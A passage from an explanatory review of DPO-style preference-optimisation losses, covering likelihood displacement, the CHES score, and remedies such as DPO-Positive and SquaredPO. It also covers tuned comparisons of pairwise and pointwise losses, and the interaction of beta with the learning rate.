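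Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent objectives can still train differently, because their gradients and behaviour on small samples differ, but still advises choosing between them based on numerical stability rather than expected performance. This advice would be sound for two formulas that differ only by a constant or a change of units, but most of the methods in DPO's group differ by more than that.

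Claims that two losses are not equivalent are more reliable, because one counterexample is enough to prove them. Gaikwad correctly separates KTO from DPO, but attributes the difference to a weight that varies between pairs. KTO actually doesn't need pairs, and its baseline depends on the batch. The clearest counterexample concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that standardises each response's reward against the other responses sampled for the prompt. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their standardised rewards are 2 units apart. Adding two more responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, reduces that gap to about 0.9. A loss that gives every response a fixed score can't reproduce this change.

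## Why can the preferred response become less likely during training?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. The running pair has log-ratios of +2 and −4. Log-ratios of −10 and −16 would give the same margin and loss, but the policy would then produce the preferred response about 22,000 times less often than the reference model. The IPO loss also depends only on the margin, so both responses can become less likely under IPO too.

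Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss goes down but the average log-probability of the preferred responses ends lower than it started. The log-probability often rises briefly before it falls. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, saw this pattern in a small Qwen model, and *ACPO* (2026) reports it for models that process images and text. Once a response's probability starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained a Llama 3 model with DPO for four passes through a summarisation dataset. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 per cent became less likely again in each of the next three.

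### How one response drags the other down

A DPO step pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down, but both pushes change the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so to a first approximation, and apart from a common positive factor, the changes are

change in log π(y_w|x) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

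change in log π(y_l|x) = g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

Jian and colleagues derive an equivalent result for probabilities. The preferred response becomes less likely when g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and g_l to be longer than g_w. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.2, the preferred response changes by −0.2 and the dispreferred one by −2.8, so the margin still grows by 2.6.

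Similar responses have similar gradients. If both begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel in the margin and have no effect on training. After the first difference, the same word may appear in both responses in nearly the same context, so the preferred response's gradient raises its probability while the dispreferred response's gradient lowers it. The decrease can be larger than the increase if the dispreferred response is longer, because its gradient adds up over more tokens. It can also grow during training, since the gradient of a token's log-probability usually grows as the token becomes less likely. This probably explains why the preferred response's probability often rises first and falls later.

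The algebra guarantees only that a DPO step widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Jian and colleagues also claim that it always widens the gap between the probabilities themselves, but that gap shrinks when the preferred response's probability starts near one and falls close to zero, as in one of Razin's experiments below.

Training on other pairs can also make a preferred response less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely, and most other responses barely changed. A step on the whole dataset made many preferred responses less likely, which they attribute to similarities in meaning between responses from different pairs. Their theorem, which leaves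 out the effect of one response's update on another, predicts that a response becomes more likely whenever it wins more often in the data than the policy implies. According to the theorem, a response that always wins should therefore always become more likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the fall in preferred responses' likelihood to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. The regularising term it proposes kept that likelihood roughly constant during DPO training.

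### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues studied a simplified case in which each prompt contained a statement and the model answered with one token to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts, measured at the point in training when the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

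| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
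| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

In the table, different spellings include the same word with a space in front, which counts as a separate token. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table all come from pairs with similar meanings. Displacement also occurred with IPO and in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

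"Yes" can become more likely from a comparison between "no" and "never" because of how the model's output layer scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a vector called the hidden embedding, then scores each token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. For a single pair, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

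A made-up example with one dimension shows this. Let the unembeddings be +1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and −2 for "never". The preferred response is "no" and the rejected one is "never", so training moves the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. Each unit of movement raises the score of "yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "no" by 1 and "never" by 2. If the model starts at 90 per cent "no" and 5 per cent each for the other two, then after three units of movement "no" has fallen to about 4 per cent and "yes" has risen to about 96 per cent. The log-probability margin between "no" and "never" has still grown by 3, as the loss requires.

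Jian and colleagues argue instead that the probability goes mainly to the response that was already most likely. They asked a small model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out its most probable answer. That answer also became more likely. This makes sense if the other responses keep their relative proportions, because each then gains probability in proportion to what it already had. But this account can't explain Razin and colleagues' results, in which the preferred token was the most likely at the start. Razin and colleagues say it is generally hard to describe which longer responses will gain probability.

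### A score that predicts the fall

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could change each one separately, considers only the immediate effect of training, and sets a group of coefficients to one because most turned out to be positive.

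They tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by ranking the preference pairs by score and training separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Groups with higher scores produced larger falls in the likelihood of the preferred responses, and in the groups with the lowest scores those responses became more likely. Two simpler measures didn't predict the fall. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden embeddings.

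The score also depends on response length. Suppose every position in the running pair had the same hidden embedding, with norm 1. With 20 preferred and 26 dispreferred tokens, the score would be 20 × 26 − 20² = 120. If the response lengths were reversed, it would be −156. Razin and colleagues found that the dispreferred response is often the longer one in pairs with high scores. They filter data with a length-normalised version, which would be zero in both cases.

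### When training made models refuse less

In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness. The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. DPO widened the margin between the better and the worse refusal but moved probability from refusals to compliance,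 much as training on a preference for "no" over "never" had raised the probability of "yes".

Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15 per cent had a similar effect, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less than filtering did.

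### Do trained models rank the pairs correctly?

The preferred response can become less likely during training and still be more likely than the dispreferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures how often the trained policy makes the preferred response at least as probable as the dispreferred one. Most of the preference-trained models it tested did so less than 60 per cent of the time on common datasets. The results below are for AlpacaFarm, with log-probabilities either summed or averaged over tokens.

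| Model | Correct, summed | Correct, averaged | Median ideal, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B chat | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The ideal is the accuracy that perfect DPO or RLHF training would reach with the true preference rates, and its median is taken over a range of betas. The ideal is high because a small beta magnifies weak preferences. At beta = 0.1, a 60 per cent majority multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 58, enough to reverse most errors in the reference model. But the reference models ranked many pairs wrongly, and DPO rarely reversed those errors, partly because of the shrinking weight that Yang and colleagues later analysed.

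Low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean poor answers. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their summed log-probability. The study doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response often stayed more likely than the dispreferred one even as its own probability fell, so displacement and wrong rankings are separate problems.

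### Remedies that change the loss

The simplest remedy is to add −λ × log π(y_w|x) to the DPO loss, which pushes up the preferred response's probability whatever the margin. In the gradient example above, where the running pair has a weight of 0.035, any λ above 0.007 would make this probability rise instead of fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term with length-normalised DPO and saw little displacement, but it did not run the same training without the term.

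DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the preferred response only if it falls below its reference probability. With s_w for its log-ratio, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid(beta × [h − λ × max(0, −s_w)])

This is ordinary DPO until s_w becomes negative. After that, training pushes the preferred response up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the dispreferred response down. Cal-DPO sets fixed targets for the log-ratios, +5 and −5 at beta = 0.1, which also limit how far training pushes the dispreferred response down.

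*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines three loss terms and uses no reference model. The first is a likelihood term for the preferred response. The second penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the dispreferred response, because a bad answer can still contain good grammar and valid reasoning. The third widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities but switches off once the preferred response's is higher by 1.5. In the running pair the gap is already 4, so only the first two terms act, and they raise the probabilities of both responses.

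Pipano and colleagues change the divergence in f-DPO, a DPO variant that replaces the KL penalty. They show that the f-DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the solution to this second problem gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability, where c is the point at which the function φ that defines the divergence reaches its minimum. For the KL divergence c is 0.37, so even the preferred response's probability falls by at least 63 per cent. If φ has its minimum at 1 or above, the bound does not force the probability to fall.

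Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses φ(u) = (log u)²/2, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. This function isn't convex, and they prove that it doesn't need to be. The score of a response becomes (log u)/u, which peaks at u ≈ 2.7. The loss therefore stops raising the preferred response's probability at that peak and lowers it beyond.

The table compares these losses for the two sets of log-ratios from the start of the section, with beta = 0.1 for the losses that use it. The SLIME values are calculated assuming that all tokens in the dispreferred response are equally likely.

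| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −4 | Log-ratios −10 and −16 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, λ = 0.01 | 0.917 | 1.037 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.437 | 0.913 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.0 | 346.0 |
| SLIME, published settings | 4.94 | 6.26 |
| SquaredPO | 0.000 | 0.000 |

SquaredPO has almost no loss in either case, so it would not reverse a large fall that had already happened. It limits the fall because a pair reaches the point where it hardly affects training sooner than under DPO. At a log-ratio of −4, the dispreferred response already has a score of −218, compared with −4 under DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the minimum is necessary to prevent displacement but not that it is sufficient. In their experiments the preferred responses still became less likely, though by less than with DPO.

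### Remedies that change the data or the update

Filtering by CHES score removes similar pairs before training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. They use DPO when the ratings of the two responses differ by at least 0.5, and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response when the gap is smaller. A pair with a small rating gap need not have a high CHES score, since two very different answers can be equally good.

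*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ComPO, which avoids computing a gradient on difficult pairs. ComPO makes small random changes to the policy's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines the yes-or-no results into an update direction. A change that made both responses less likely would fail the check even if it widened the margin between them. ComPO still uses ordinary preference losses for the clearer pairs.

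### Independent tests

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds. DPO-Positive scored 53.6 per cent, Cal-DPO 52.2 and plain DPO 49.8. Neither variant's difference from plain DPO was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. That may be a misreading, since at beta = 0.1 the loss starts at 50.7 and is still 10 for the running pair.

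*PVminerLLM2* (2026) compared preference losses on extracting structured information from patients' messages, where the two responses in a pair were often nearly identical. On the main measure, which combines precision and recall, DPO-Positive scored 72.4, DPO 70.2, Cal-DPO 66.8 and IPO 54.5. The paper's own method scored 81.4, a reported gain of 4.4 points over the fine-tuned model. This implies that the model started at about 77 and that all four existing losses made it worse. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that protecting the preferred response isn't enough when pairs are this similar.

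Razin and colleagues tested CHES filtering on safety training and left open whether it would help with general instructions. Pang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on difficult pairs from general chat data improved the model, so discarding such pairs can waste useful data. But they measured difficulty by ratings, so their result does not test CHES filtering. The likelihood term has some independent support, because Razin and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method and found that it stopped the fall in refusals.

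The results for SquaredPO, SLIME and ComPO come from their developers. On summarisation, DPO's win rate against the starting model was one point higher than SquaredPO's after one pass through the data, which is within the margin of error. After four passes, DPO's win rate had dropped to 35 per cent, while SquaredPO's was 51 per cent. SquaredPO therefore avoided the damage from long training but barely improved on the starting model. Afanasyev and Iov report better results for SLIME than for DPO and SimPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but they used one fixed setting for each method. Their SimPO margin of 0.2 is below the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues report higher win rates for ComPO on several model families, and changes in likelihood consistent with less displacement.

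### When a fall is harmless or expected

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If this works well, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples is

E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

with y drawn from the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can only fall once the policy starts to change. If the divergence is 3, the log-probability of a typical preferred response drops by 3 on average, wherever the probability goes. This can't be the only cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues also observed it without initial fine-tuning.

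Even the exact RLHF solution can make a preferred response less likely, because "preferred" only means better than the response it was compared with, and other responses may be better than both. Suppose that 1 per cent of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and nearly all the others, including y_w, have a reward of 0. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy makes y_w about 220 times less likely, because it moves most of the probability to the better responses. DPO has no data on responses outside its pairs, so whether training moves probability to the better ones depends on how the network generalises.

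Razin and colleagues point to DPO's success in training chat models as a sign that displacement is often harmless in that setting. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It proposes CoDPO, a variant that reduces the fall in the preferred response's probability. When a judge model compared CoDPO with plain DPO on 7,220 prompts, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

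## Which loss does best when all are tuned with equal care?

No single loss does best when researchers tune each one. In a comparison of eight losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues found DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO roughly equal, and all four beat the pointwise losses on three of the five models tested. A second study, on school mathematics, found no DPO variant that significantly beat the original.

### Why published results disagree

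Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats DPO, and the margin depends on how well the researchers tuned DPO. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B on the same two datasets, SimPO led by only 0.8 points, about the standard error of each score. DPO scored 8.6 points higher than in the earlier study, and SimPO scored 5.7 points higher.

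Part of the difficulty is that no default beta suits every task. The best value for DPO was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B trained for chat, 0.05 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained to summarise, and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on mathematics. The usual default of 0.1 was right for mathematics but about 33 times too large for chat.

Papers also differ in the model they start preference training from. ORPO did much better after a separate fine-tuning stage than in its original one-stage form, so the choice of starting model can favour or penalise it in a comparison. After fine-tuning on only about 10 per cent of UltraChat, or 21,000 conversations, the losses generally reached at least 95 per cent of the score they achieved with the full dataset.

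The benchmarks also contribute to the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure how often a judge model picks the trained model's answers over those of a fixed baseline model. Neither checks whether an answer is correct. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers, but the standard Arena-Hard score does not.

Correcting for length can change which loss scores higher. With Mistral 7B, IPO led SimPO by 24.5 to 23.1 per cent on the length-controlled score, but SimPO led by 23.3 to 21.8 on the uncorrected score. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led by 22.3 to 15.9. Researchers could therefore present either loss as better by choosing the benchmark.

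### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested every loss using the same two stages, fine-tuning and then preference training. For chat, they fine-tuned two Llama models and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then trained them on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For most losses, they tried at least six values of beta, each with three or four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

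They also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions to math problems. A program can check the final answers, so these results don't depend on a judge model. The table gives the best result for each loss. The first four losses are pairwise and the next four are pointwise.

| Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
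|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
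| ASFT | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and the mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks. For the summaries, GPT-4o compared 500 of the model's outputs with reference summaries. With seven losses, the model's summaries won between 90 and 93 per cent of these comparisons. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the differences between these losses could be due to chance.

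With Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. The average gap was 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, while the four pairwise losses were within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss with Mistral 7B, and on MT-Bench, where a different judge, Kimi K2.5, rated the Llama 8B models' answers.

The type of score matters less than whether the loss compares pairs. ORPO, which did best, uses odds, while DPO and IPO use log-ratios to the reference model, yet all three did about equally well. ASFT also uses odds, but it is pointwise and came last on Llama 8B.

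A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce such a separation. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. On all four measures used with Llama 8B, the pairwise group's lead was larger than any other division would have produced, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. With Llama 3B, the p-value was also 0.014 for the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score and Arena-Hard, but it was 0.057 for the length-controlled score and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

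The four results for Llama 8B aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same eight models. The test also treats each loss's best model as a single observation, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training. They did check that no loss had won through one lucky setting, by averaging each loss's three best runs on AlpacaEval 2. The lowest pairwise average, ORPO's 25.7, was still higher than the best pointwise average, 22.8.

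On mathematics, the gap was smaller and depended on the benchmark. With Qwen 14B, the pairwise losses averaged 1.5 points more than the pointwise ones. Their lead was 3.8 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only 0.3 on the easier GSM8K, where Cal-DPO had the highest score. With Qwen 7B, the two groups' scores overlapped, and Cal-DPO and ASFT beat SimPO.

The search was thorough but not perfectly equal. With Llama 8B, SimPO had only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to beta, both based on its developers' advice. Some of the best settings were also at the edge of the range tried. With Qwen 14B, seven of the eight losses did best at the lowest learning rate, and SimPO did best at the highest beta. A wider search might have improved these scores, perhaps by different amounts for different losses.

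KTO is not among the eight losses. Its closest relative, APO-zero, trailed the pairwise losses with Llama 8B, so KTO might also trail them on paired data. But APO-zero lacks KTO's estimated baseline, so only a direct test could settle this.

### Does prompt bias explain the gap?

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, their term for the average score the model gives to a prompt's responses. This average does not indicate which response is better, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their order unchanged.

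Such a shift leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. At beta = 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are log-ratios of +5 and −5, while the running pair has +2 and −4. The squared terms therefore pull the preferred response up three times as hard as they push the other one down, which also raises the average. The hypothesis is that moving these averages uses some of the model's capacity, leaving less for pairs that it still ranks wrongly.

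This would matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If a task is easy, the model can remove the bias and still rank the responses well. If it is too hard, the model has no spare capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. In this account, summarisation is the easy task, chat with Llama 3B is the hard one, and chat with Llama 8B falls in between.

To test the idea, they trained tiny neural networks on artificial pairs. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1, and each response had a quality score. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to both responses' scores whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The network received the prompt and the resulting score as input and learned to rank the responses. It could rank every pair correctly by outputting the score unchanged, but a pointwise loss also rewards it for subtracting the added 0.9.

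Averaged over 1,000 random seeds, all the losses were equally accurate without the added bias. With it, the pointwise losses removed more of the bias but were less accurate than the pairwise losses in networks with three hidden units. The difference disappeared in networks with more than four. Results from trained language models partly supported these findings. With Llama 8B, more of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts under pairwise losses than under pointwise ones, but the results for the 3B model were mixed.

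The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it may not explain the whole gap in language models. Nobody measured task difficulty separately from the results, so the explanation would fit whether or not a gap appeared. The best pointwise settings also used very small betas, at which some of the losses exert little force on the average. For NCA with Llama 8B, the best beta was 0.0003. At that beta, if a pair's log-ratios were −200 and −300, NCA would pull the preferred response up only 14 per cent harder than it pushed the other one down. DPO applies equal force to both, so the two losses would train the model in nearly the same direction.

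Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other losses, forward-KL f-DPO and AlphaPO, which transforms the average token probability. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons on the Qwen models, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the scores used in both losses are always negative. The pointwise loss is designed to push the preferred response's score above zero, which is impossible here, so the weight it puts on raising that score never falls below half its maximum. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the score might have made the comparison fairer.

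### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* covers more losses but tunes them less. It uses the same learning rate for every variant and fixes each one's other settings at what it describes as the published defaults. The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, each with five random seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the score was the share of 1,319 held-out problems that the trained model solved.

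Eleven variants scored higher than plain DPO's 49.8 per cent. ORPO scored highest at 53.9, while AlphaPO scored 41.7 and SimPO 38.2. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance, so the study divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. Only SimPO, which scored 11.5 points lower than DPO, differed significantly from it at the stricter threshold. ORPO's lead had a p-value of 0.013, which was too high to pass.

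The study's SimPO result is weak evidence of how the method performs when used as intended. The study set beta to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, recommend a beta of at least 2. With the study's settings, the preferred response reaches the target margin only when its tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the other response's. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on the larger Qwen models, the best beta was 20.

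The lack of significant gains also doesn't show that the variants are equivalent, because several could be a few points better than DPO without passing the test. The study claims an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five seeds and the stricter threshold, a difference would have to be about 7 points to be detected that reliably.

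A bug in the training code gave every seed the same data order, and the study fixed it for its main comparison of algorithms. For the 20 variants, however, it reports that 12 ended with identical losses on all five seeds, yet its table shows accuracy varying across seeds for every variant. Identical training and a deterministic test should give identical scores, so the source of the variation is unclear. In the corrected main runs, DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points. If that figure applied to the variants, ORPO's lead would be significant.

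### How rankings change with model size

The same study trained models of four sizes with fewer methods. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for three of them. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts a number found elsewhere in the output.

| Training | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
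| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, while supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA made little difference in a test at 3 billion parameters, so the study attributes the reversal to model size.

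Formatting explains much of SimPO's rise. Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, and DPO leads. Formatting also distorts the results at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7 per cent under strict scoring and 62.9 under flexible scoring. DPO raised the strict score to 16.5 in the original run but lowered the flexible score to 42.9.

The study ranks four factors by the size of their effect: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online rather than offline training, and 1 for the loss function. The study's own data show that the last figure is too low. It matches the 1.2-point spread between DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters before the seed fix, but that spread grew to 3.2 points after the fix. At 7 billion parameters, the four preference losses differ by 5.6 points under strict scoring and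 4.0 under flexible scoring.

The figure for model size mostly reflects a gap that existed before any of this training, when the 7B model already scored 56 points more than the 0.5B model. A larger model also costs more every time someone uses it, whereas switching to another loss costs almost nothing. The hierarchy is a fair reminder that a better loss can't make up for a much weaker model, but it doesn't help a developer who has already chosen a model decide which loss to use.

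Scores on a benchmark like GSM8K are also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. GSM8K scores varied by 19.3 points across five training methods, including one form of reinforcement learning, at 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the same models varied by only 0.5 points, and SimPO rose from last place to second. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the trained models again differed by about 0.5 points on average. These tests don't measure the quality of open-ended answers, which most preference training aims to improve, so the study doesn't show how the 20 variants would compare as chat models.

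### Why beta and the learning rate need tuning together

Both studies depend on how beta and the learning rate interact. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that beta both determines how large a margin the loss favours and multiplies the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, halving beta therefore halves the first training step unless the developer doubles the learning rate.

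This can reverse the usual expectation that a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the HelpSteer3 dataset at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence was 0.54 per token at beta = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at 0.002, but at 0.0005 the policy barely moved.

A simple model of training reproduces this pattern. Suppose that a pair stops affecting the policy once its weight, beta × sigmoid(−beta × h), falls below a small threshold τ. The margin at which this happens is

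h = log(beta/τ − 1)/beta

which is largest when beta is about 4.6 × τ. If beta is below 2 × τ, the weight starts below the threshold and the policy never moves. A threshold of 0.0006 fits the HelpSteer3 runs, which puts the peak near beta = 0.0028. At beta = 0.01, the margin is about 60 per cent of its peak value.

The DPO loss doesn't reveal these differences, because it depends only on the product beta × h. The running pair has a loss of 0.437 at beta = 0.1 and a margin of 6. It would have the same loss at beta = 0.01 and a margin of 60, although the policy would have moved much further.

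Kruzhilov found this in real training. Two runs on UltraFeedback had the same product of beta and learning rate (0.01 × 0.001 and 0.02 × 0.0005). Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, judged by a Qwen model, differed by about 14 points. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair differed in KL divergence by a factor of about ten. Equal products don't always lead to equal losses, but these cases show that a developer can't choose beta by picking the run with the lowest DPO loss.

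The 14-point difference between two runs of the same loss is larger than the 7.4-point gap between the best and worst losses on Llama 8B. These figures come from different models and judges, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers who try only one setting per loss could easily mistake the effect of the setting for the effect of the loss.

To fix this, Kruzhilov subtracts log 2 from the DPO loss and divides the result by beta. The optimum stays the same, but beta no longer multiplies the gradient. The loss now differs between the two cases above, at −2.6 for the running pair at beta = 0.1 and −25.6 for the pair with the larger margin. The new version isn't meant to train better models, and eight pairs of runs, with the learning rate rescaled to match, showed no significant difference between the versions.

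Most of these experiments used plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels most of beta's effect on the step size. Kruzhilov still found the problem with AdamW, a common version of Adam, when beta was very small. All the experiments used LoRA on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

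The comparison of eight losses is less exposed to this problem. Gorbatovski and colleagues used Adam, varied beta and the learning rate together for most losses, and judged the chat models by their answers instead of their training loss. They also plotted Llama 8B's AlpacaEval 2 scores against KL divergence, and the pairwise losses again scored higher, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

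## What do these losses gain and lose against RLHF?

Contrastive losses save time mainly because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. However, it then learns only from responses that already exist, and in most controlled comparisons it performs somewhat worse than a policy trained on its own samples. Developers can recover much of the difference by collecting new pairs from the policy as it improves, but they then lose much of the time saved.

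### What the savings amount to

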